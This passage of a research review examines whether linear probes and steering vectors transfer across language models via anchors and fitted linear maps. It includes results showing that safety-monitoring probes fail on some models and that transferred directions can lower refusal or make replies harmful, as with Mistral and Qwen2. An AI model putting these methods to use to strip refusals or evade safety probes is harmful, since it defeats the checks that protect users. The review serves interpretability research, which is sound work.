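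retention = (AUROC of transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of target's own anchored probe − 0.5)

With a selected source, retention was 91% for predicting the correct trivia option, 99% for predicting the option the model would choose, 85% for safety and 88% for mathematics (0.280/0.318 on MATH). The transferred MATH probe did as well as a raw probe trained on the target with the target's own labels.

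Retention varied a lot within these averages. It was only 59% on two-option TruthfulQA, but almost complete on MMLU and SciQ, which raises the trivia average.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer, so a raw probe from one runs on the other without conversion. This allows a direct test of whether the anchors are necessary. On the trivia tasks, raw probes had an average AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.94 for anchored probes. On the safety tasks, raw probes averaged 0.50. Their trivia scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.70 depending on the dataset, question and direction of transfer, so a raw probe can look useful on one dataset by luck and rank examples backwards on another.

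Some probes also worked when both the dataset and the model changed. Probes fitted to MATH in one model had an AUROC of 0.705 in another model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A raw probe moved between the same datasets within one model scored 0.630. Safety probes did less well when both changed, scoring 0.651 from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat and 0.796 in the other direction.

### The correct option and the chosen option

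The trivia results are weak evidence that models share a truth direction. Each prompt contains a correct answer and at least one incorrect answer, and the probe has to predict a letter. A direction that separates true statements from false ones would not give the letter.

A probe could instead read which option the model is about to choose. When the model is usually right, this is nearly the same as predicting the correct option. On balanced two-option questions, a probe that perfectly read only the model's choice would have an AUROC equal to the model's accuracy. Its AUROC could be higher if it also read the model's confidence. The transferred probes did worst where the models were most often wrong. The six models were right on 96% of two-option SciQ questions, 87% of MMLU questions and 69% of TruthfulQA questions, and the probes' AUROCs were 0.99, 0.96 and 0.73.

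The most extreme case is Llama-3.2-3B, which answered only 56% of the two-option TruthfulQA questions correctly. Probes from the other five models had an average AUROC of 0.46 on it. Its own probe still worked well, so its activations contained information about the correct option. Across all 36 combinations of target model and trivia dataset, the rank correlation between the target's accuracy and the average AUROC of transferred probes was 0.98. Bakker and Louizos conclude that transfer may be less reliable for models that do badly at a task. But the same correlation would appear if the transferred probes mostly detected which option the target chose. Scoring the probes only on questions that the target gets wrong would be a good way to separate the two explanations.

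The mathematics task has a similar weakness. Problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so a probe that recognised hard problems would transfer even if it detected nothing about the target's own reasoning. Kazei's comparison with classifiers that see only the question would be a useful control here too.

### Models on which the probes fail

Bakker and Louizos also tested their probes on models from outside the pools, after fixing the probes and the choice of source. Each cell of the table gives the AUROC of the target's own anchored probe, then that of the transferred probe. OLMo-3 and Gemma-3 have no MATH entry because they were already in that pool.

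| Task | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.886 / 0.807 | 0.924 / 0.865 | 0.930 / 0.856 |
| MMLU, two options | 0.930 / 0.931 | 0.977 / 0.979 | 0.970 / 0.976 |
| BeaverTails | 0.951 / 0.792 | 0.856 / 0.630 | 0.852 / 0.575 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.896 / 0.876 | 0.869 / 0.726 | 0.731 / 0.669 |
| MATH | – | – | 0.787 / 0.524 |

The trivia probes worked on all three models. On Toxic-chat, the safety probes did well on OLMo-3 but poorly on Gemma-3 and GPT-OSS. The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because only 1 to 5% of these models' replies were unsafe. With 200 replies in each test set, some scores depend on two or three unsafe examples. Toxic-chat is a better test because about 10% of the replies were unsafe, but the result for Gemma-3 still varied a lot between runs, with a standard error of 0.114. GPT-OSS's own probe was also weak on Toxic-chat,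 so part of its low transfer score reflects a weak signal rather than a failure to transfer.

That explanation does not apply to the MATH result for GPT-OSS, because the model's own probe reached 0.787. Its activations therefore contained a linear signal about whether the solution would be correct, yet probes from the other models did little better than guessing. Unlike the four source models, GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Bakker and Louizos suggest that this may have contributed, but they cannot separate it from other differences in design and training.

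Some probes also failed within the original pools. On BeaverTails, Mistral-7B's probe had an AUROC of 0.43 on Llama-3.1-8B, although Llama's probe reached 0.83 on Mistral. Across both safety datasets, Mistral's probes were the worst of the six on other models, averaging 0.66, while other models' probes worked fairly well on Mistral, averaging 0.84.

Probes transferred slightly better within a model family than across families, with average AUROCs of 0.849 and 0.808 on the safety tasks. A difference in size could matter much more. In a separate test on MMLU, a probe from Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.948 on Llama-3.1-70B, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe. But a probe from the 70B model scored only 0.505 on the 1B model, whose own probe reached 0.682, so transfer can fail even between models from the same developer.

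### Recall at a fixed rate of false alarms

AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, but someone using a probe has to pick one. Bakker and Louizos therefore also measured recall at a 10% false positive rate, which is the share of positives a probe catches when it wrongly flags 10% of negatives (random guessing would catch 10%).

| Task | Positive examples | Anchored, own model | Transferred, selected source |
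|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Unsafe replies | 82.0% | 63.5% |
| Toxic-chat | Unsafe replies | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| MATH | Correct solutions | 49.1% | 38.7% |

On BeaverTails, the probe misses twice the share of unsafe replies after transfer, 36% instead of 18%, although AUROC falls only from 0.949 to 0.864. On two-option TruthfulQA, transferred probes caught only 34% of positives. These rates assume a cut-off that gives exactly 10% false positives on the target, and setting that cut-off in practice requires knowing how the target's safe replies score.

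### Matching the anchors by their distances

Anchored probes work only if the models arrange the anchors in similar ways. To test this, Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which in the target model and tried to match the 600 safety anchors using only the distances between them. They recovered 20.7% of the matches, compared with 0.16% for random matching. Between models from different families, they recovered fewer matches (10.3% on BeaverTails and 5.3% on Toxic-chat), but still far more than chance. Probes that used the recovered matches had an average AUROC of 0.790, close to the 0.832 they reached with the true matches, so many of the mistakes were probably swaps between anchors with similar positions.

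This is good evidence of shared structure across whole sets of texts, but it does not predict which probes will transfer. Across 90 comparisons, the agreement between two models' anchor distances had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the average AUROC of probes moved between them. CKA did not reliably predict that AUROC either. The earlier example of models E and G shows how such measures can fail to predict transfer.

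### Ten behaviours in five families

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, compared concept directions across models, which Bakker and Louizos had not done when they moved probes. They used instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and Microsoft's Phi-4, with 300 anchors from 15 existing benchmarks. They read activations from one layer of each model, at the last token of the prompt.

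For each of ten behaviours, they computed a difference in means d from 100 pairs of prompts. They then expressed it by its cosine with each anchor activation, after subtracting the average anchor activation from all of them:

u = (cos(d, a₁ − ā), …, cos(d, a₃₀₀ − ā))

Here a₁ to a₃₀₀ are the anchor activations and ā is their average. Because u has 300 entries in every model, directions from models of different widths can be compared. The average cosine between directions for the same behaviour was 0.79 for pairs of models among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between Gemma and the other four.

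Probes were also trained on the anchor coordinates of four models and tested on the fifth. The table gives average cosines and AUROCs for each behaviour. "Four" refers to Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.

| Behaviour | Positive and negative prompts from the same benchmark? | Cosine, four | Cosine with Gemma | AUROC, four | AUROC, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
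| Refusal | Yes | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | No | 0.94 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Science | No | 0.57 | −0.08 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Factuality | No | 0.83 | −0.12 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Sycophancy | Yes | 0.85 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Toxicity | No | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment | Yes | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Emotion | Yes | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Gender bias | Yes | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
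| Racial bias | Yes | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

The probe correctly identified which of the ten behaviours a prompt belonged to 83% of the time on the four models and 16% of the time on Gemma, where guessing gives 10%. On the four models, the refusal probe also worked on new sets of prompts, with AUROCs of 0.96 on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, and 0.81 on JailbreakBench.

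### What the agreement depends on

For four of the behaviours, the positive and negative prompts came from different benchmarks. The "factuality" direction runs from opinion-poll questions to exam questions, and the "toxicity" direction runs from news articles to offensive online comments. These directions may represent subject, length or format as much as the behaviour they are named after. These four behaviours were also the easiest to detect, with an average AUROC of almost 0.99 on the four models, compared with 0.92 for the other six.

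The average cosine among the four models is 0.81 for the behaviours that mix benchmarks and 0.78 for those that don't, so the mixing does not explain the agreement between models. But it does cast doubt on the claim that the shared directions represent behaviours. Even the "refusal" direction comes from harmful and benign requests, so it mixes refusal with harmfulness in the way Zhao and colleagues described.

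The choice of layers could also have raised the cosines. For each model, Kim and Han tried seven depths and chose the one that agreed most with the other models on these same behaviours. This requires labelled prompts for every model, including the one they later treat as unseen. The choice seems to have little effect on detection, since the average AUROC over all five models was 0.91 when they read every model five-eighths of the way through, about the same as with the chosen layers. But they chose the layers to maximise the cosine, so the 0.79 is probably somewhat too high.

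Anchor coordinates can make different directions look alike. Suppose the anchors are the four reviews in the earlier model E, at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but their products with the four anchors are (4, 2, −2, −4) and (2, 4, −4, −2), and the cosine between these lists is 32/40 = 0.8. The cosine is high because the anchors vary mostly along the model's first coordinate, so the products mostly measure that coordinate. A cosine of 0.79 would therefore be easier to interpret alongside the average cosine between *different* behaviours in different models. The probe's 83% accuracy at telling ten behaviours apart shows that the anchor coordinates largely keep the behaviours distinct.

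### Why Gemma stands apart

Kim and Han found that Gemma-2-9B's directions were only weakly aligned with those of the other models, except for mathematics, and that the directions for science and factuality pointed slightly the opposite way. They repeated the comparison with the smaller Gemma-2-2B, which also differed from the rest.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that Gemma represents everything differently. Hu and colleagues found high similarity between most pairs of base models, including Gemma 2, and Bakker and Louizos's trivia probes worked as well on Gemma-3-12B as on models in their original pool. In Kim and Han's own experiments, a probe trained only on Gemma had an AUROC of 0.92 on Mistral, compared with 0.94 to 0.95 for probes trained on Llama, Qwen or Phi alone. If Gemma organised these behaviours completely differently, that probe should have failed.

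The problem may be that a single strong pattern in Gemma's activations dominates their cosines with the anchors and hides a direction that Gemma shares with other models. One pattern similarly hid the resemblance between two sentiment directions in Khan and colleagues' Qwen models. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that Gemma-3 models are anomalous on one measure of the residual stream, but look much more like Llama, Mistral and Qwen when the measure leaves out the first token. The anomaly is absent before training. Kim and Han read the last token, so an anomaly in the first token alone would not explain their result.

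Gemma's design is another possible cause. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) describes how Gemma 2 normalises the output of each attention block before adding it to the residual stream, which Llama and Qwen do not do. Neither paper tests whether these features affect probe transfer. A simple test would be to remove the strongest patterns from each model's anchor activations and see whether Gemma's cosines with the other families rise.

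Gemma's low score may also be partly due to the layers Kim and Han chose for the other models. When they read every model at a layer five-eighths of the way through, Gemma's layer stayed the same, but average accuracy at picking the behaviour rose from 70% to 74% and the differences between models shrank.

### Steering through anchors

To steer a new model, Kim and Han had to turn anchor coordinates back into a vector in that model's own space. They averaged u over the source models to get a list c, then used its entries to weight the target's anchor activations:

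v = Σ cᵢ (aᵢ − ā) / |aᵢ − ā|

This method needs only the target's activations on the anchors. The experiment tested v in Mistral-7B, with the other four models as sources, and compared it with Mistral's own difference in means and with a random direction. The table shows results at steering strengths of −5, 0 and +5. The refusal rows give the share of replies that Llama Guard judged safe, and the sentiment rows give a score from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

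| Test | Direction | −5 | 0 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, WildJailbreak | From other models | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| | Mistral's own | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| | Random | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | From other models | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| | Mistral's own | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| | Random | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Refusal, XSTest | From other models | 0.54 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
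| | Mistral's own | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| | Random | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Sentiment | From other models | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| | Mistral's own | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| | Random | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The transferred direction clearly changed Mistral's behaviour. The effect was largest when Kim and Han subtracted it, which made the replies less safe. Adding it had a smaller effect on WildJailbreak, the benchmark that supplied the refusal direction, where the rise from 0.81 to 0.86 could easily be chance with 100 prompts. On JailbreakBench, adding the direction raised the share of safe replies by 32 percentage points, but a random direction also raised it by 14.

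Kim and Han call the share of safe replies the "refusal rate", but it also includes replies that are harmless only because they are confused or off topic. The random direction may therefore have made more replies count as safe by making them less coherent or relevant. Counting actual refusals and checking whether Mistral still answered harmless requests would better measure control over refusal.

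On sentiment, the gap between the scores at −5 and +5 was 0.23 for the transferred direction and 0.50 for Mistral's own. On emotion, the transferred direction also had a little under half the effect of Mistral's own. Steering along the two bias directions had no consistent effect. Steering along the mathematics direction, whether transferred or Mistral's own, reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 64% to 7% or less at both extremes, and a random direction reduced it to about 15%.

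The conversion itself may weaken the steering, because converting a direction to anchor coordinates and back changes it. With model E's reviews as anchors, the direction (1, 1) becomes a multiple of (9, 1), which is 39 degrees away, even without transferring it to another model. The conversion exaggerates whatever varies most among the anchors, which here is the topic of the review.

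## Can a fitted linear map carry probes and steering vectors between models?

A linear map fitted on unlabelled text can carry a probe from one model family to another and keep most of its accuracy, but it usually carries steering vectors less well. The clearest evidence comes from three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Most of the rest comes from different sizes of one model, or from maps fitted on the concept's own texts, which almost guarantees success. A fitted map estimates one model's activation directly from the other's, unlike the anchor methods.

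### Fitting the map

A researcher runs a source model A and a target model B on the same texts and records one activation from each model for each text x. The task is then to find a matrix M and a constant vector b such that

h_B(x) ≈ M h_A(x) + b

An affine map multiplies an activation by a matrix M and adds a constant. The usual way to fit one is the ridge regression that Gurnee and Tegmark used to predict places and dates, but with B's whole activation as the target. The two models can have different widths, because M has one row for each coordinate of B's activation and one column for each coordinate of A's. For a map from LLaMA-3.1-8B to Gemma-3-12B, M has 3,840 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 16 million weights.

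If the map is fitted on fewer texts than A has coordinates, the regression can usually match B's activations perfectly on those texts and still be wrong about new ones. The texts also have to vary along a direction for the regression to determine how to translate it. Fitting only on English text, for example, provides little information about how to translate the direction that separates English from Hungarian.

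### Separate rules for steering vectors and probes

A steering vector is a change in the activation. If we add δ to A's activation, the map's estimate of B's activation changes by

[M(h_A + δ) + b] − [M h_A + b] = Mδ

The constant cancels, so the steering vector for B is Mδ.

A probe w turns an activation into a score, w·h_A. To use it on B, we have to estimate A's activation from B's, which requires a second map fitted in the reverse direction:

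h_A(x) ≈ N h_B(x) + c

Substituting this estimate into the score gives

w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The probe for B has weights Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the transpose of N (N with its rows and columns exchanged). The constant w·c shifts every score by the same amount, which affects the cut-off but not the AUROC.

Suppose B is a copy of A with the first axis doubled and the second halved, so that (x, y) becomes (2x, 0.5y). The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5). The reverse map halves the first axis and doubles the second, so a probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2). The two vectors are identical in A but 62 degrees apart in B.

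The table shows what happens if we use the wrong rule for the probe.

| Text | Activation in A | Score in A | Activation in B | Score with (0.5, 2) | Score with (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 4) | 7 | (6, 2) | 7 | 13 |
| Second | (5, 1) | 6 | (10, 0.5) | 6 | 20.25 |

The correct probe reproduces A's scores, and the wrong one reverses their order. Steering has the same problem, since adding (0.5, 2) to B has the effect of adding (0.25, 4) to A, which is almost entirely a push along the second axis.

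### Different sizes of one model

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used both rules on three pairs of models: Pythia with 70 and 160 million parameters, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models in each pair differ in size but share a developer, a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and training data. The researchers trained the forward and reverse maps together on web pages, with an added penalty when one map failed to undo the other.

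A probe from the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate on the larger one as the larger model's own probe, averaged over eight classification datasets. To test steering, Chen and colleagues used the Gemma pair, with the difference in means between English and another language as the steering vector. They counted how often the model answered English prompts in that language. Without steering, it almost never did. The table gives percentages for six of the 20 languages.

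| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Vectors for German and Spanish transferred almost completely, while the transferred Hungarian vector failed in the 2B model, although that model's own Hungarian vector worked well. Transfer was generally better for languages that were more common in the web pages, as we would expect if the map was fitted on too little text in the other languages. The French vector from the 2B model worked in the 9B model, whose own French vector barely worked, so a target's own vector is not always an upper limit on how well a transferred one can work.

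Chen and colleagues got weaker results when they steered tuned Gemma models to follow formatting instructions. They suspect that the map handled the markers around chat messages badly, because ordinary web pages don't contain them.

They also tested how much of the whole activation the map preserved. They replaced the 9B model's activations at one layer with activations mapped from the 2B model, then ran the remaining layers. The prediction loss rose from 2.36 to 3.28, which is worse than the 2B model's loss of 2.52. A map can therefore lose much of the information the target model uses to predict text and still carry a German steering vector nearly intact.

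Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) also worked with Gemma-2 2B and 9B in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*. They fitted their map for the base models on ten million tokens of The Pile, a public text collection, and added chat data for the tuned models. Vectors that reduced refusal had about the same effect whether they came from the target model or the other model, although each point on the paper's curves averages only 15 replies.

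On a set of multiple-choice questions, Bello and colleagues found a high correlation between the 9B model's preferences when steered with its own vector and when steered with the vector mapped from the 2B model. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the model prefers some answers to others even without steering, so two vectors that did nothing would also produce a high correlation. Comparing how much each vector changes the preferences would avoid this problem. The paper's formula for the mapped vector also includes the constant b, which should cancel. Keeping it adds the same offset to the mapped vector for every concept.

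*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map on the models' output vectors for words instead of their activations. It reports successful steering with vectors from other models in the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, even when the models had different widths.

None of these experiments shows that a map works between families. Bello and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models that share a tokenizer and training data, and leave transfer between families as an open question.

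### Maps fitted on the concept's own texts

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) moved steering vectors across model families, using tuned versions of Llama2-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B. They tested 11 concepts, including happiness, fear, sycophancy and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). In their main experiment, vectors from other models worked about as well as the target model's own. For corrigibility in Llama2, the average probability of the intended answer rose from 63.8% to 91.2% with Llama2's own vector and to 91.4% with either Qwen2's or Llama3.1's.

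However, Huang and colleagues fitted each map on the same pairs of texts that they had used to compute the steering vector. Suppose the source model's activations are (1, 0) on a positive text and (0, 1) on a negative one, and the target model's are (5, 2) and (7, −3). A linear map can send both source activations exactly to the target's activations on the same texts. It then sends the source's difference, (1, −1), to (5, 2) − (7, −3) = (−2, 5), which is the target's own difference. This would happen even if the target's activations were random numbers.

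This generally happens when there are fewer texts than source coordinates. Huang and colleagues had at most 1,000 pairs (2,000 texts) per concept, and the activations of these three models have more than 3,500 coordinates. The near-perfect match on corrigibility would therefore occur even if the models had nothing in common.

Their second experiment is a real test, because they fitted each map on texts about a different concept. On multiple-choice questions, vectors from another model still raised the probability of the intended answer in 38 of 42 cases. On free-text answers, which GPT-4o mini scored, the vectors raised the score in only 26 of 42 cases, and many of the differences were small. For harmfulness, 88 to 98% of replies were harmful with maps fitted on the concept's own texts and 32 to 94% with maps fitted on another concept's, compared with 0 to 4% without steering.

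These results are good evidence that some steering vectors transfer between Llama and Qwen. However, the multiple-choice concepts all used the same question format, so the fitting texts resembled the test questions more than ordinary prose would. The map was clearly necessary. Llama2 and Llama3.1 have the same width, so a vector from one can be added directly to the other. When Huang and colleagues did this without a map, the probability of the intended answer was between 28% and 56% for all seven multiple-choice concepts, mostly near the 50% expected from random choice.

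Huang and colleagues also moved a harmfulness vector from Qwen2 0.5B to Qwen2 7B, a larger model in the same family. The vector made more than 85% of the larger model's replies harmful, while the smaller model's rate never exceeded 54%. They describe this as a weak model steering a strong one. But they again fitted the map on the concept's own texts, so the map largely rebuilt the vector from the larger model's activations.

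Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues also moved steering vectors between models, in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025). Sadeghi and Becker describe this work as covering transfer between families as well as sizes. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder trained on the data used to build their steering vectors, and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. A nonlinear map is also harder to interpret as evidence of a shared direction. The change it predicts for B depends on A's starting activation as well as on δ, so a single direction in A need not correspond to a single direction in B.

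### Neutral text and three families

Sadeghi and Becker avoided these problems by fitting their maps on Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the concepts. They used tuned models from three families (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B), each at a layer about 44% of the way through. They used each of 8,000 sentences twice, once in full and once cut off at the end of a word halfway through, so that the last token fell on the same word in all three models despite their different tokenizers. They fitted the maps on 12,800 of the resulting 16,000 texts and held out the rest.

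They carried probes and steering vectors from each of the three models to the other two, using one rule for probes and another for steering vectors. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering increased the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, they measured how much it increased the model's preference for continuing a review with words such as "great" over words such as "terrible". They calculated probe retention as Bakker and Louizos did, relative to the target's own probe. Steering retention is the effect of the carried vector divided by the effect of the target's own difference-in-means vector.

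The table gives both as percentages. It also gives the maps' R² on the concept texts, which measures how well the maps predicted the target's activations.

| Source → target | Truthfulness: map R² | Probe | Steering | Sentiment: map R² | Probe | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Qwen | 0.16 | 81 | 64 | 0.33 | 89 | 93 |
| LLaMA → Gemma | 0.26 | 89 | 44 | 0.47 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen → LLaMA | 0.14 | 83 | 54 | 0.24 | 91 | 65 |
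| Qwen → Gemma | 0.25 | 88 | 53 | 0.37 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → LLaMA | 0.15 | 91 | 62 | 0.23 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.13 | 89 | 69 | 0.28 | 91 | 81 |

Probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, and steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of their effect. Probes retained more than steering vectors in 11 of the 12 cases. These results are the best evidence so far that a direction found in one model family can be useful in another, because the maps were fitted without the concept texts or their labels.

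The evidence that probes transfer *better* than steering vectors is less firm. Before running the experiments, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count retention of at least 80% as strong and below 50% as weak. Only one of the 12 cases, truthfulness from LLaMA to Gemma, showed strong transfer of the probe and weak transfer of the steering vector. Two sentiment cases, LLaMA to Qwen and Gemma to Qwen, showed strong transfer of both. The other nine were inconclusive because steering retention fell between the two thresholds. The cases are also not independent, since each model is involved in eight of them.

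AUROC also makes the probes look better preserved than they are. The target probes' AUROC was already close to 1, where even a large loss of separation lowers it only slightly. For example, if the scores in each class follow a bell curve and a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 loses a third of the distance between the two class averages, its AUROC falls to about 0.895, and its retention is still 84%. When Sadeghi and Becker measured that distance instead, the probes kept 65 to 79% of it, and they retained more than the steering vectors in nine cases rather than 11.

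Errors in the maps may explain some of the lost steering effect. The maps' R² was 0.48 to 0.70 on new Wikipedia text but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the concept texts. But a higher R² did not always mean better transfer. For truthfulness, the map from LLaMA to Gemma had the highest R² on the concept texts and the lowest steering retention, while the map from Gemma to Qwen had the lowest R² and the highest steering retention. R² mostly reflects the patterns that account for the most variance, and truthfulness may not be one of them.

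Sadeghi and Becker tested a third concept, which they call "unknown". Its direction separates factual questions with no correct answer among six samples from those with at least one. The models declined to answer most questions in the first group, so the direction may largely represent abstaining. Carried probes kept 89 to 96% of their above-chance AUROC. Steering with the target model's own vector turned 18 to 44% of its uncertain wrong answers into "I don't know" or a similar reply, and carried vectors had 30 to 79% of that effect. The difference between probing and steering was larger for this concept than for sentiment.

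### What happens under the wrong rule

The choice of rule also matters in practice. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma with the steering rule, retention was between −10 and 17%, compared with 86 to 91% under the probe rule. When they carried Gemma's steering vectors to LLaMA and Qwen with the probe rule, retention was between −13 and 7%, compared with 62 to 81% under the steering rule. A researcher who used one rule for both could easily conclude that Gemma's concepts don't transfer.

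Carrying probes with the steering rule, which is the wrong rule for them, did less damage between LLaMA and Qwen, where the probes still kept 62 to 86% of their above-chance AUROC. The probe and steering rules give the same result when the map is a rotation, so they should give similar results when it is close to a rotation.

Sadeghi and Becker also fitted a rotation on the same neutral texts. It carried probes about as well as the unrestricted maps in 10 of the 12 cases. It did clearly worse in the other two, which carried sentiment probes into Gemma, where retention was 57% from LLaMA and 76% from Qwen. They did not steer with the rotation, but *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) does use rotations for steering. It fits each rotation on one set of concepts and tests it on others whose names have different word stems. It concludes that language and vision models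 agree approximately up to a rotation.

### Steering with a vector that points elsewhere

In 10 of the 12 cases, the carried difference-in-means vector had a cosine of 0.53 to 0.81 with the target model's own vector. The exceptions were the two sentiment vectors carried into Gemma, with cosines of −0.17 from LLaMA and −0.02 from Qwen. These two were no closer to Gemma's own vector than vectors computed from shuffled labels, but they still had 72% and 70% of its effect.

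A carried vector can have the same effect as the target model's own vector despite a negative cosine between them, if much of the target's vector has no effect on the behaviour. Suppose only the first coordinate affects sentiment, Gemma's own vector is (1, 5), and the carried vector is (1, −1). Their cosine is −0.55, but both raise the first coordinate by 1. Gemma's sentiment vector seems to contain a lot of variation unrelated to sentiment. Used as a probe, it has an AUROC of only 0.63, while a probe that corrects for variation within each class reaches 0.98. Carried directions that included some of this correction had positive cosines with the corresponding directions in Gemma, up to 0.50 from LLaMA and 0.64 from Qwen.

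So transfer can succeed even when two difference-in-means vectors do not align. This also supports the earlier suggestion that a strong pattern in Gemma's activations hides directions that Gemma shares with other families. Kim and Han found low cosines for Gemma using difference-in-means vectors, which such a pattern would distort most.

### The best probe is a poor choice for steering

Researchers who want to carry a direction to another model also have to decide which direction to carry. Sadeghi and Becker used one formula to produce the series of directions in their earlier comparison:

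w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d

Here d is the difference in means, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for this variation, and a very large λ leaves d almost unchanged.

In the earlier example of reviews whose topic adds the same random amount to both coordinates, d is (2, 0) and the best probe is (1, −1). If that amount has variance 1, the formula gives a direction proportional to (1 + λ, −1). As λ approaches 0, this approaches the best probe. With λ = 1 it is (2, −1), and with λ = 9 it is (10, −1), which is nearly parallel to the difference in means.

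In the three real models, the best probes had λ at one to three times the average variance per coordinate within a class. The best steering vectors had λ at 10 to 316 times that variance, which put them much closer to the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths with a coarser series of directions. The best steering vectors were closer to the difference in means than the best probes were in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA, where the difference in means did not steer truthfulness at all.

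The earlier finding that sentiment probes steered about as well as the difference in means depends on the texts used. In that experiment, probing used up to 120 words of a review, while steering used a 24-word opening followed by "Overall, the experience was". When Sadeghi and Becker used the shorter text for both, the direction with λ equal to the average variance had 22 to 54% of the steering effect of the difference in means, compared with 76 to 100% in the earlier experiment. The best direction for probing still differed from the best direction for steering in all three models.

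The same choice affects transfer. For truthfulness, the source's direction at that λ, carried with the steering rule, had 15 to 56% of the effect of the target's own difference in means. With a λ ten times as large, it had 41 to 74%. For sentiment, it had 60 to 95% at the smaller λ and 79 to 120% at the larger one, so in some cases a carried vector had a larger effect than the target's own difference in means. Carrying one vector for both probing and steering would therefore reduce performance even with a perfect map.

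### Weak transfer between smaller models

A less formal experiment from 2026 gave much weaker results between families. An independent researcher compared six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, using 10,000 texts from The Pile. The table gives CKA, corrected for the inflation that width causes, over nine depths in each model.

| Pair | Highest CKA | Average CKA |
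|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Pythia-2.8B | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The scores between families were low but above chance, as none of 500 random shuffles of the texts scored as high. They were far below the 0.7 that Hu and colleagues found for most pairs of base models. Hu and colleagues compared the same words in controlled prompts, while The Pile mixes web pages, code and many other kinds of text.

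The researcher then used maps fitted on the same general text to transfer probes between models. Between the two Llama models, a transferred probe for sports news was 97% accurate, compared with 98.6% for the target model's own probe. A transferred sentiment probe was about 75% accurate, compared with 86% for the target's own. From Gemma to Qwen, accuracy was 71% for sports news and 64% for toxic text, and the sentiment probe was no better than guessing. The researcher judged transfer between families too weak to be useful.

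Sadeghi and Becker's probes kept 89% and 91% of their above-chance AUROC when moved from Gemma to Qwen, so the weak result does not hold for those two families in general. The weak result came from models four to six times smaller, and under the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, smaller models should resemble one another less. But small size alone does not prevent probe transfer or text matching, since Chen and colleagues carried probes between much smaller Pythia models, and Gabriel and colleagues used linear maps to match many texts between small models of different families.

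The two experiments used similar amounts of fitting data, 10,000 and 12,800 texts, but different kinds of text. Sadeghi and Becker's short Wikipedia sentences may have been closer to their test texts than The Pile was to the other experiment's news, reviews and toxic sentences. The experiments also used different layers. The smaller one used the pair with the highest CKA, layer 18 in Gemma and layer 23 in Qwen, which are about 70% and 80% of the way through the models. CKA is a poor guide to a particular concept, as the example of models E and G showed.

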